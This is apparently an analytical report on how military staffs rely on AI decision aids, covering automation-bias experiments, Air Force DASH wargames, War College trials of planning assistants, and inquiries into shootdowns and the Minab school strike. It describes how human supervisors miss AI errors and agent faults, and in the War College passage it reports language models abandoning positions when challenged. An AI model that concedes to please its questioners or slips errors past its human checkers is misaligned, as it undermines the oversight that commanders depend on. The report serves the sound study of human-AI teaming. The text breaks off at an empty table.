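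A short introduction to AI might make headquarters officers more trusting of it before it makes them more discerning. The study can't confirm this because it compared different people at one moment and did not follow anyone through a course.

Horowitz and Kahn also found that people changed their answers most often when the adviser was described as a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was described as still in testing, they preferred the algorithm to the human. People who had answered every practice round correctly changed their answers on the machine's advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who had got every round wrong.

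### Serving soldiers and targeting advice

Experiments with serving personnel are rarer. The largest recent one is *Black Box Warfare*, a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*. The researchers rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and ran two experiments on how its advice affected combat decisions. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendations reduced this aversion and led participants to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully.

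This result weakens the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. It doesn't show that they were wrong to resist, because an officer can have good reasons to refuse a strike near civilians even if the machine has identified the target correctly. Explanations that make people more willing to accept advice help when the advice is sound, but they could also lead people to approve a bad target.

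### When the machine is nearly always right

In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong half the time and participants saw only ten pictures. Software in a headquarters may be right for days before it makes a serious mistake, and by then people may have stopped looking for mistakes.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people notice an automated system's failures. Forty people steered and managed fuel in a flight simulator while also checking for malfunctions that the automated system had missed. For some, the system's reliability stayed the same throughout, either high or low. For others, it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than people whose system varied. When monitoring was their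 only task, people caught failures very efficiently in both conditions.

The experiment thus linked inattention to consistent system performance and to having other work to do. Kahn and colleagues quote a similar comparison from a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, in which people made more automation-bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one that varied between high and low accuracy. Kahn's team infer that greater accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The comparison does not isolate the effect of accuracy, because the tools also differed in consistency, and in the simulator people became less attentive even when the system was consistently poor.

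Visible failures seem to restore attention, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, whose work sometimes contained faults that were not obvious. Participants found and fixed 12 of 24 of these faults when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but the pattern fits the simulator result. Participants who missed a fault were often highly confident, and seeing the outcome of the previous round did not lower their confidence.

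Wrong advice can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

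The fall is far larger than any in the aircraft experiments. One reason may be that the radiologists saw the suggestion while they were deciding, whereas the cadets had already committed to an answer. The study doesn't isolate the effect of the ten correct suggestions, because it compares correct advice with wrong advice. It does show that people with long professional experience can still depend on a label.

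An unreliable tool is still not preferable to a reliable one. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a highly reliable aid improved people's accuracy on difficult tasks, while a less reliable one did no better than no aid. Neither made a difference on easy tasks. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were wrong, but correct alerts greatly reduced the number of errors.

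The prescribing experiment also measured errors of omission, which the West Point aircraft exercise could not capture because, as Kahn's team point out, participants in its control rounds had no chance to reconsider.

### Analysts with AI search and summaries

An experiment in Germany, reported in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025), came closer to ordinary intelligence work. Thirty people received 50 news articles and a list of questions from an imaginary military leader about the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. Some participants, chosen at random, could use deepCOM, which answers questions with references to the full texts, shortens each paragraph to a sentence, and highlights names, places and times. The rest worked without these features.

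The articles made the task fairly realistic. About a third were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing and a third were unrelated to it, although every article contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas". They also included rival explanations. Western governments said the Syrian air force had dropped the gas, while Syria, Russia and Iran said a conventional bomb had hit a store of gas held by insurgents. Participants had to cite a source for each answer and then estimate how likely various statements were.

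Under time pressure, people with the AI features produced better assessments than the control group, and their probability estimates were closer to those of experts. They were no more confident in their sources. This is some of the best evidence that such tools can help an analyst who has too much to read. The experiment compares whole ways of working, much as a headquarters would have to.

The result covers only 30 people and one event. Agreement with experts is a weaker standard than agreement with what happened. Because participants had search, summaries and highlighting together, the experiment cannot show how much the summaries contributed. One of the researchers works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. Nitzl and colleagues report limits when information is ambiguous or contradictory. In further tests with other settings, the summaries took too much from the model's general knowledge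 instead of the article. Analysts could accept some of these additions without noticing, even if their results improve on average.

In a trial at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, described in Small Wars Journal (2026), officers used language models for mission analysis, the second step of the planning process. According to the account, AI sped up text-heavy tasks and helped where the group lacked expertise, but people still had to check whether the results were realistic, deal with graphics and make the final judgement. A quicker draft saves time only if checking it takes less time than writing it without AI would have.

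Even sceptical readers may take more from a summary than they realise. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants who read AI summaries alongside user reviews said they preferred the reviews and sided with them when the two conflicted. Yet the summary had more influence than the reviews about twice as often as participants said it did. An officer who says "I only use the summary to get started" may sincerely believe this but underestimate the summary's effect.

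### Source links and displayed uncertainty

A link lets a reader check a summary, but the source has to support the exact claim. *Where did you get that?* (2025) matched sentences in machine-written summaries of cyber-threat reports to the passages that supposedly supported them. In one case the summary contained invented material, and in another it had "very likely" where the source had "likely". A hurried analyst who followed the link in the second case would find a passage on the right subject and might well miss the change.

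*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of how people check an AI agent's work. Participants missed small but important errors in a long list of the agent's steps. With a redesigned display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. If staff officers responded the same way, their increased confidence would be misleading to a commander.

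Displaying the machine's confidence has had mixed results. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people managed uncrewed vehicles with an automated adviser. Showing them information about its reasoning helped them use it more accurately, but showing its confidence level did not improve accuracy, speed or workload. Some earlier experiments, in which participants also had another task to do, had found benefits from graded warnings. People with no time to check the advice may depend more on a confidence score, and a watch officer handling several problems at once is closer to their position.

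The form of the display may matter too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) cites a study in which ranked levels of uncertainty helped people adjust their reliance on a model. It also cites a study in which seeing each step of a language model's work made people more critical but overloaded them, and did not improve the team's performance.

### From seven seconds to a staff shift

The West Point result is good evidence that young officers in training do not automatically accept what an AI tells them, but the study's error rates are not a sound basis for estimating how staffs will perform.

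The cadets formed a judgement before the machine gave its own, whereas an officer who opens Maven sees a yellow box already on the screen. The cadets could also check the answer in every round that counted towards the error rate, but much staff work is more like the later rounds, where they could not. An intelligence officer with a summary of forty reports has no equivalent of the wing tip to check, and the enemy's intentions may not appear in any of the reports.

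The public also answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI became much more familiar in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, and they doubt that the average person's understanding of AI had changed much. But they attribute some of the cadets' stronger AI background to new tools that appeared between the two dates. A new public sample in 2025 would have shown how much of the difference remained.

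The cadets in the experiment worked alone, and none were tired, responsible for lives or outranked by someone who favoured the machine's answer. In a headquarters, a lieutenant who doubts a hostile symbol may have to persuade a major who has already briefed it. Real teams might do better than the cadets, because colleagues can catch one another's mistakes and staffs can telephone the observer or request another drone pass. They might also do worse, if each person assumes that somebody else has checked. Kahn's team recommend experiments with teams, sergeants and mid-career officers.

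Controlled experiments of this kind are hard to run because qualified people are scarce. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) tested an AI system with four Brazilian Air Force image analysts, two officers and two enlisted personnel, each with at least four years' experience. The researchers call their work a pilot evaluation and explain that few people have the training the task requires. With only four participants, one analyst's poor performance can change the result.

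None of the papers surveyed in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* tested whether AI-assisted intelligence led to faster, more accurate or better-calibrated decisions.

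## Military exercises and wargames with AI planning tools

Exercises resemble a working headquarters more closely than experiments on individual cadets do, because teams work on realistic problems under time pressure and the organisers can judge their plans. The most quoted results come from a US Air Force series, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

### How a DASH experiment works

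Each DASH lasts two weeks and takes place in an unclassified office in Las Vegas, which makes it easier for companies and allies to take part. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025) describes the method. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, first work through a scenario with the tools they use at their home stations to set a baseline. Teams of programmers watch them, write software to help with one decision, and improve it as the battle managers try it in similar scenarios.

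In the first DASH, in spring 2025, AI tools made decision-making seven times faster, and an Air Force colonel called the tools' errors "on par with human error", according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The staff used the tools in their second scenario, after practising on a similar one, so some of the gain may have come from experience.

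### DASH-2: four hundred times as many plans

In July 2025, DASH-2 tested a task called "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an already identified target. The choice often includes supporting forces, such as an intelligence aircraft and a data link. Six companies and a team of military programmers wrote tools for the task.

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that leads DASH, told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) turned these figures into a rate. People took about 320 seconds per plan and the software about 0.8 seconds, which makes the software about 400 times faster.

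That is the ratio of plans produced per second. The first set of plans arrived 120 times sooner, and the rest of the difference comes from the machine writing more plans. A commander carries out only one plan, and someone has to check it first. If an officer spent a minute checking each of the ten machine plans, the work would take just over ten minutes instead of 16, a saving of about 37 percent. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The article does not explain why this differs so much from the general's numbers.

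The general also said that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", and the faults were subtle. In an example he gave in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software might pair a target with a weapon that relies on an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, which can block the sensor's view. An officer who knew the weapon but not the forecast would not notice the error.

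The software was only partly to blame for such mistakes. The commander of the squadron that hosts DASH told DefenseScoop that some wrong answers arose because the Air Force had not supplied any weather variables. People consider the weather without being told to, but anyone who writes a planning tool has to list the things that experienced staff consider automatically, and the staff may not realize they are considering them.

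The official account was more favourable. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) claims a gain in accuracy in its headline, but its text describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". This is consistent with the general's remarks if people's plans were often faulty too. According to the release, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Ohlund said those figures were for a single company's tool.

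Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At 70 percent validity, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 faulty ones, and an officer spending a minute on each solution would need 100 hours to find them. The tools ranked their solutions, so people would probably look only at the top few. Commanders therefore most need to know how often the top-ranked solutions were sound, but the Air Force has not published that figure.

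### What a viability score measures

A plan is viable if the force could carry it out as written. Suppose a tool proposes that two aircraft strike a missile launcher at 14:00. A judge can check whether the aircraft have the fuel to get there and back, whether the base has the weapon in stock, whether the weapon's sensor works in the forecast weather and whether the tanker arrives in time. A plan that fails any of these checks is not viable.

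US Army doctrine requires a course of action to be feasible, suitable for the mission, acceptable in its risks and use of resources, complete, and clearly different from the alternatives. Three hundred solutions that differ only in which of several identical aircraft drops the bomb might all be viable, but they would give the commander only one real option.

Knowing that plans are viable also doesn't show which one is best. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes comparing plans by their probability of success, expected damage and reliability, using an AI wargame to estimate them. These estimates are forecasts, so judges cannot check them the way they can check whether a plan has enough fuel.

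The score also does not measure whether the operational picture behind the plan is accurate. If a launcher left a month ago and the database still shows it, a well-made plan to strike it still counts as viable. In DASH-2 the organisers supplied the targets, so the battle managers and the tools could choose an unsuitable weapon but had no chance to discover that a target site was a school or an empty field.

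### DASH-3: 97 percent against 48

DASH-3 followed in September 2025 with American, British and Canadian participants. The tools had to plan a sequence of actions, such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship, rather than choose a weapon. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account for the Air Force, reports that 97 percent of the plans from the best tool were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met the standard.

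Ohlund said the tools could produce plans in under a minute and were up to 90 percent faster than traditional methods. These figures don't quite match, because a 90 percent cut from 19 minutes leaves nearly two minutes. The tools were much faster by either figure, but the difference in quality is more interesting.

The 97 percent score came from the best of seven teams' tools, and the Air Force has not published the other six scores. Selecting the top scorer after the event overstates its accuracy, because the winner is usually lucky as well as good. If all seven tools had a true accuracy of 85 percent and judges scored 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 93 percent. Luck could not explain the whole gap between 48 and 97 percent, but it could hide much of the difference between the best tool and the one a headquarters happens to buy.

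The number of plans is unknown, as is the scoring method, including who the judges were and whether they knew which plans came from a machine. That last point matters because the team that leads DASH had already publicly praised AI tools after the first two experiments.

Ohlund gave further reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the participants outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants used unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. They had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing documents, including tables of missiles and jammers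 with their chances of success, and work fast under pressure.

The tools received the same 20 pages, but programmers at the company with the best tool first put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages for the software. The quoted planning time excludes these hours of work. In a war, someone would have to repeat some of this work whenever the enemy fielded a new jammer or an ally sent data in a different format.

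DASH-3 did not fully test the tools on weather, which had caused trouble in the earlier experiments. The simulation could not handle weather properly, so staff introduced it through "white carding", in which an organiser announces an event such as a closed airfield or a delay. A tool could respond correctly to a closed airfield and still choose an infrared weapon for a cloudy day, so the 97 percent figure does not show that the programmers had fixed this fault.

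The organisers monitored the output for fabrications and saw none. This is plausible because the tools worked from a fixed set of documents, which makes fabrication less likely. Henley defines hallucinations as "incorrect or irrelevant outputs", but even the best tool produced some plans that failed, so the organisers must have used a narrower definition. Their result is more reassuring the more outputs they checked. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, finding no cases in 100 outputs is still compatible with a true rate of about 3 percent, and finding none in 1,000 with a rate of about 0.3 percent.

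Even with these qualifications, the best tool probably outperformed these particular people at this particular task. The rules were explicit, there was too much to remember, and, as Ohlund put it, "the computer does not forget". Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools as a starting point. She described some of their outputs as "about 80% solutions", which suggests that a plan judged viable may still need a good deal of work.

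The 48 percent figure should worry anyone who relies on human checking as the safeguard. The general had argued after DASH-2 that a person must confirm each plan is viable. But people whose own plans failed half the time, on problems outside their training, may not notice when a machine's plan fails for the same reason. For example, an officer who has never used a jammer can't tell that the software has chosen the wrong one. The published results compare people alone with machines alone, so they don't show how good people's choices of plan were when they had a tool's help.

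Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use. His team counts generating courses of action as one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute. A later article in Small Wars Journal credits DASH with cutting "adjudication time", the time umpires need to decide the outcome of a wargame move, from hours to minutes, but the published figures are for planning time, which fell from minutes to seconds.

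### Chained tools in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked several tools in an experiment called MASH. The first tool recommended what could be done about a target, the second ranked the forces that could do it, and the third added the support they would need. Different companies wrote them, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data from one to the next.

Chaining AI tools brings the experiment closer to real staff work, but errors can accumulate, as they do in layered assessments. If three tools are each right 90 percent of the time and err independently, only about 73 percent of the final plans will be free of error, unless a later tool corrects an earlier one's mistake.

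The Air Force has published no viability score for MASH to compare with the 97 percent. Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way but early trends showed faster decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes an air battle manager whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time. The gain is large, even if a week of practice explains part of it. The captain also called the tool's options accurate.

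In September, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) described a further DASH, which also produced no published accuracy figures. The official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley), focuses on cooperation between the services and the ease of swapping one company's software for another's. The accounts of the 2026 experiments therefore offer no newer figure to compare with the DASH-3 result.

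### A brigade that kept AI out of its plans

The 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division gave each staff section a chatbot trained on military doctrine for an April exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where units fight a live opposing force. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* reports that the staff used AI for mission analysis and for drafting orders. The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, told reporters that they did not use it to develop courses of action because language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", but said it could test courses of action before a battle.

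Bell said that within half an hour of receiving the division's order, the brigade could send a warning order, which gives subordinate units early notice of a mission. Battalions had their orders 72 hours before a defensive battle and used the extra time to build obstacles and rehearse. The defence held against three simulated chemical attacks.

Drones and other sources also sent the brigade's intelligence section more than 25,000 spot reports in ten days, about one every 35 seconds. No staff of that size could read so many closely, and the section used AI to process all of them. Bell said this helped the brigade make sense of the battlefield, but he did not say how many reports the software misread or missed.

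Bell's judgement about language models is consistent with DASH-3, where the tools calculated routes, fuel and timing. A chatbot trained on manuals has no tool for these calculations unless someone connects one to it.

### The War College wargames

The least favourable evidence comes from a week-long wargame in May 2025, in which U.S. Army War College staff tried Donovan, Scale AI's planning assistant. Donovan guessed at calculations, reasoned poorly about geography and could not recall earlier exchanges unless users managed its memory. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, add that the programme paying for the licences could not pay the company to fix these faults, so Donovan did not improve.

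That July, the College again used Donovan, running on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, in two exercises. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe both in *AI Command and Staff*.

On 18 July, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a game set in the Pacific. Because of the earlier experience, the organisers initially discouraged one team from using AI. Once they allowed it, still early in the game, the team immediately asked Donovan for a solution. The plan looked sound but did not account for limited resources. The players built on it for thirty minutes before realising they could not carry it out. Even then, one of them answered, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

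Wilcox and Metcalf regard this as automation bias combined with anchoring, in which people's thinking stays close to the first suggestion. The remark fits that reading well, but Wilcox and Metcalf do not report how the other players did without AI, and a confident colonel with a bad first idea can hold a team back just as long. The aircraft experiment at West Point and the mammogram study are better evidence of how often people defer to wrong advice. The game adds a case in which wrong advice shaped half an hour of a group's work and still had influence after the fault was discovered.

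The other exercise took place on 1 July. Newly trained Army strategists had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they had not simply followed it. Afterwards the lead facilitator pointed out that nobody had considered Taiwan, whose security might well affect how the United States should respond to China. Taiwan was not mentioned in the scenario, the students' papers or Donovan's output.

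### Can a model see what everyone has missed?

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude from the Taiwan case that generative AI cannot reason abductively. Philosophers normally use "abduction" to mean inferring the best explanation for an observation. If an enemy column stops short of an undefended bridge, an officer who guesses that it has run out of fuel is reasoning this way. Wilcox and Metcalf instead define abduction as "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable", a definition Wilcox and William Barry had used in a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute. They argue that a model trained on existing knowledge can only extend old patterns, while command decisions often have no precedent.

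The exercise gives this claim little support. The students, who were presumably capable of abduction, also missed Taiwan. The subject had ample precedent, since public writing about conflict between the United States and China discusses Taiwan at length. A simpler explanation is that the model, like the students, kept to the framing of the documents it received. Wilcox and Metcalf write that no amount of prompting will produce unforeseen insights from a limited model, but they do not describe anyone asking Donovan what the proposals had left out.

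They acknowledge that their evidence from both games is "anecdotal and experiential". Others dispute the general claim. Silver and colleagues, for instance, expect AI to bring in perspectives that a planning team lacks. In DASH-2, battle managers told DefenseScoop that working with capabilities from other services had shown them options they would not normally consider, such as using a satellite instead of risking a reconnaissance aircraft. Those options were already in the scenario, though, so this was a wider search of a known list, which is easier than finding a consideration that nobody has listed.

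GPT-4o is also several generations old. In early 2026 the War College gave four newer models, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2, the oral examination its students take. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) report in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* that all four passed, with average grades from B+ to A. The study had only eight examiners, all of whom knew they were questioning a machine.

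The examiners also noticed that the models backed down when challenged. Grok agreed at once when told that its answers were too operational, and Claude replied "Of course. You're right" when an examiner pointed out a planning error. Conceding a real error is correct, but Boyce and colleagues do not report how often the models abandoned a sound answer. If the models do this regularly, an assistant of this kind would be a poor check on a major who has already settled on an explanation.

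Boyce and colleagues believe their results support the claim about abduction, citing the Taiwan case. But the examination asked models to discuss topics that examiners raised, so it could not show whether a newer model would raise a missing topic. The War College could easily test this by giving current models the July scenario and the students' papers twenty times each, and counting how often they mention Taiwan, both when asked to identify omissions and when not asked.

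### Bounded tasks and open problems

The Air Force and War College results differ partly because the tests differed. In DASH, programmers spent two weeks fitting software to one decision, while the War College used a general assistant that nobody could improve. Either group's choice of what to report could also have exaggerated the contrast. The Air Force published the best score, and the War College researchers described two cases that illustrated their concerns.

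The tasks also differed. DASH gave the tools a target or a problem, a list of forces and a set of limits on fuel, range and time. A computer can search thousands of combinations and discard those that break the limits, and a judge can verify the result. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's programme for battle-management systems, favours narrow uses for this reason. He argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that with a narrow task, people still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like.

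The difficulty in the cyber-attack exercise was deciding what the problem included. Leaving out Taiwan broke no limit in the scenario, so a viability check would have passed a proposal that ignored it. A faster tool would not have helped either, because it could have written 300 policy papers from the same framing and omitted Taiwan from all of them.

The Pacific game belongs on the other side of this line, although it took place at the War College. Software can check whether a plan exceeds the available ships or fuel, and Donovan failed because it had no reliable way to do so. A tool built like those in DASH-3 might have rejected the plan in seconds, but it would still have needed the right stock figures, and someone would have had to know that ships and fuel were the resources that would run short.

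Ohlund said after the latest DASH that future Air Force experiments would present ambiguous situations in which people must weigh trade-offs and "there is no perfect answer", according to Henley. A single viability percentage will be less informative in those experiments. Experienced judges may disagree about which plan is better, and the organisers will need several judges to score the same plans without knowing who or what wrote each one.

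## Accident inquiries: two shootdowns and the Minab school strike

When a staff's mistake kills people, investigators can question those involved and read the computer records, so they can describe one error in more detail than any exercise or laboratory study. Official inquiries into the shootdowns by the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot missile batteries in 2003 found crews that made nearly opposite mistakes. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 involved a headquarters that used Maven. The Pentagon has investigated that strike but has not published the results, so most of what the public knows about its causes comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

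### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the Airbus for an attacking F-14 fighter. They fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's formal investigation compared the crew's memories with the data tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system. The tapes showed the aircraft climbing steadily along a normal route and transmitting a civilian identification code, but the crew had called out that it was descending and gaining speed. One operator had also briefly picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft still on the ground at the airport, and linked it to the airliner. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. The crew expected an attack and, under stress, had unconsciously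 made the data fit. The investigation called this effect "scenario fulfillment"; in Klein's terms, the crew had adopted a frame and kept it.

Aegis showed the right altitude and code but did not label the aircraft an airliner, so the case only loosely fits Kahn and colleagues' reading of it as algorithm aversion. The large screens in the control room did not show altitude, so operators had to compare successive numbers on a small readout to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

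The Patriot crews had the opposite problem. On 23 March 2003 a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether it was going to hit them. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary lists several contributing causes. The software's criteria were broad enough to cover many kinds of missile from around the world, the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery was still waiting for communications equipment that would have given it a wider air picture. Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot.

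A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach made sense for heavy missile attacks, but Iraq made only nine ballistic missile attacks during the war, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Almost everything the batteries tracked was friendly, so the base-rate problem applied here too. Even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually, and the results were lethal.

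Both crews had only minutes to decide, but many people had had time to correct the label at Minab, which had been out of date for about ten years when the missiles arrived.

### The strike on 28 February

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on the morning of 28 February 2026. At around 11:20, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, the school had just told parents that it was closing because of the war, and many had 30 minutes or less to fetch their children. Airwars counts at least two missiles, while some other accounts report three. Just Security identifies the weapon as the Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to operate in this war.

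Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In April, Minab's prosecutor revised the official total from 168 to 156. The new figure includes a six-month-old fetus. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Higher figures still circulate. In March, CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cited Iranian state media as saying that at least 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. The prosecutor and a Guardian report quoted by Airwars both gave 168 as the total number of dead, so reporters may have come to repeat the total as a count of children.

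The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper heads Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. In May he said only that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Shalev also reports that the UN mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. In September the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the finding concerns the legality of the attack without settling what part software played.

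### A label that had once been right

The school stood on land that had belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, and the rest of the base was a real target. The New York Times (2026) compared satellite images and found that the building had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building were gone, and it had three public entrances, a sports field marked on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of children playing in the yard, according to *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, a summary of CNN's reporting by the Turkish outlet Harici. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* indicates that the school was also easy to find without satellite images.

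The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies much of the U.S. military's data on foreign targets, still coded the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command. Officers there used the data to create the strike coordinates. The New York Times adds that Iran's navy had never been one of the agency's top priorities, which were Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool with no link to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times after the military first listed it, but nobody updated the database. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years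 behind schedule. In 2020, Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system.

Reporters disagree about how old the evidence on file was. Harici, following CNN, describes records more than ten years old. If those records predate the fence, anyone who looked at them would have seen one military compound. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, describes imagery that was seven years old. An image from early 2019 would have shown the school, because the painted walls and a football pitch were already visible in a commercial image from 2018. In that case the imagery was recent enough, and either nobody looked at it closely or nobody acted on it. Both accounts could be true if the file held an old text entry and a newer image that nobody had compared with it.

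### Prompts to check again

CNN reported in July that the database displayed automatic warnings when intelligence on a target was out of date and needed checking, and that only a senior officer could approve a target for the strike list. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had approved lists despite the warnings. Two of them attributed this to "expediency", a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, as Cohen recalled later that month in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. They also said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

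Analysts had thousands of records to update before the war and could not finish. Harici reports that they started with moving targets likely to be hit first and sites that threatened American forces, and gave fixed facilities a lower priority. This order makes sense for checking locations, since a missile launcher may be gone in an hour and a building will not, but a building's use can change even though its location does not.

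An officer also learns little about a particular site from a warning on an old record. Suppose 400 of 1,000 records carry the warning and 5 percent of those 400 are wrong. An officer who approves all 400 will be wrong 20 times and will probably hear about very few of those mistakes, so people can easily learn to click past the warning. It is still worth heeding when the alternative is 20 strikes on the wrong kind of building, but somebody has to provide the analysts and the hours to act on it.

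At least two other checks should have come before the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who said that reviewers normally look over planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours. If they see anything odd, they can ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. Nobody has established whether anyone asked for one at Minab. Analysts can also vet a target, an optional procedure that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command ordered it.

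The accounts describe an old label, a correction filed in the wrong place, and warnings that commanders passed over, rather than a single moment when a machine mistook a school for a naval base.

### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, an average of one every 86 seconds, and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Cooper called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The Washington Post (2026) put the American total at 5,500 targets by 11 March, and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 13,000 after a month. Israel had by then reported more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, according to The Washington Post, whose sources said both militaries were using Maven.

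"By then" means 11 March. The figures count targets hit and do not show how many of those targets Maven found, ranked or merely displayed. This matters especially for the first day, because planners had prepared much of the target list long before. Albergotti writes that the Minab compound was probably a "deliberate target" from a list that the military had compiled over decades and its lawyers had reviewed, and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets.

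Other accounts give the software a larger part:

| Account | Maven's or Claude's part in choosing targets |
|---|---|
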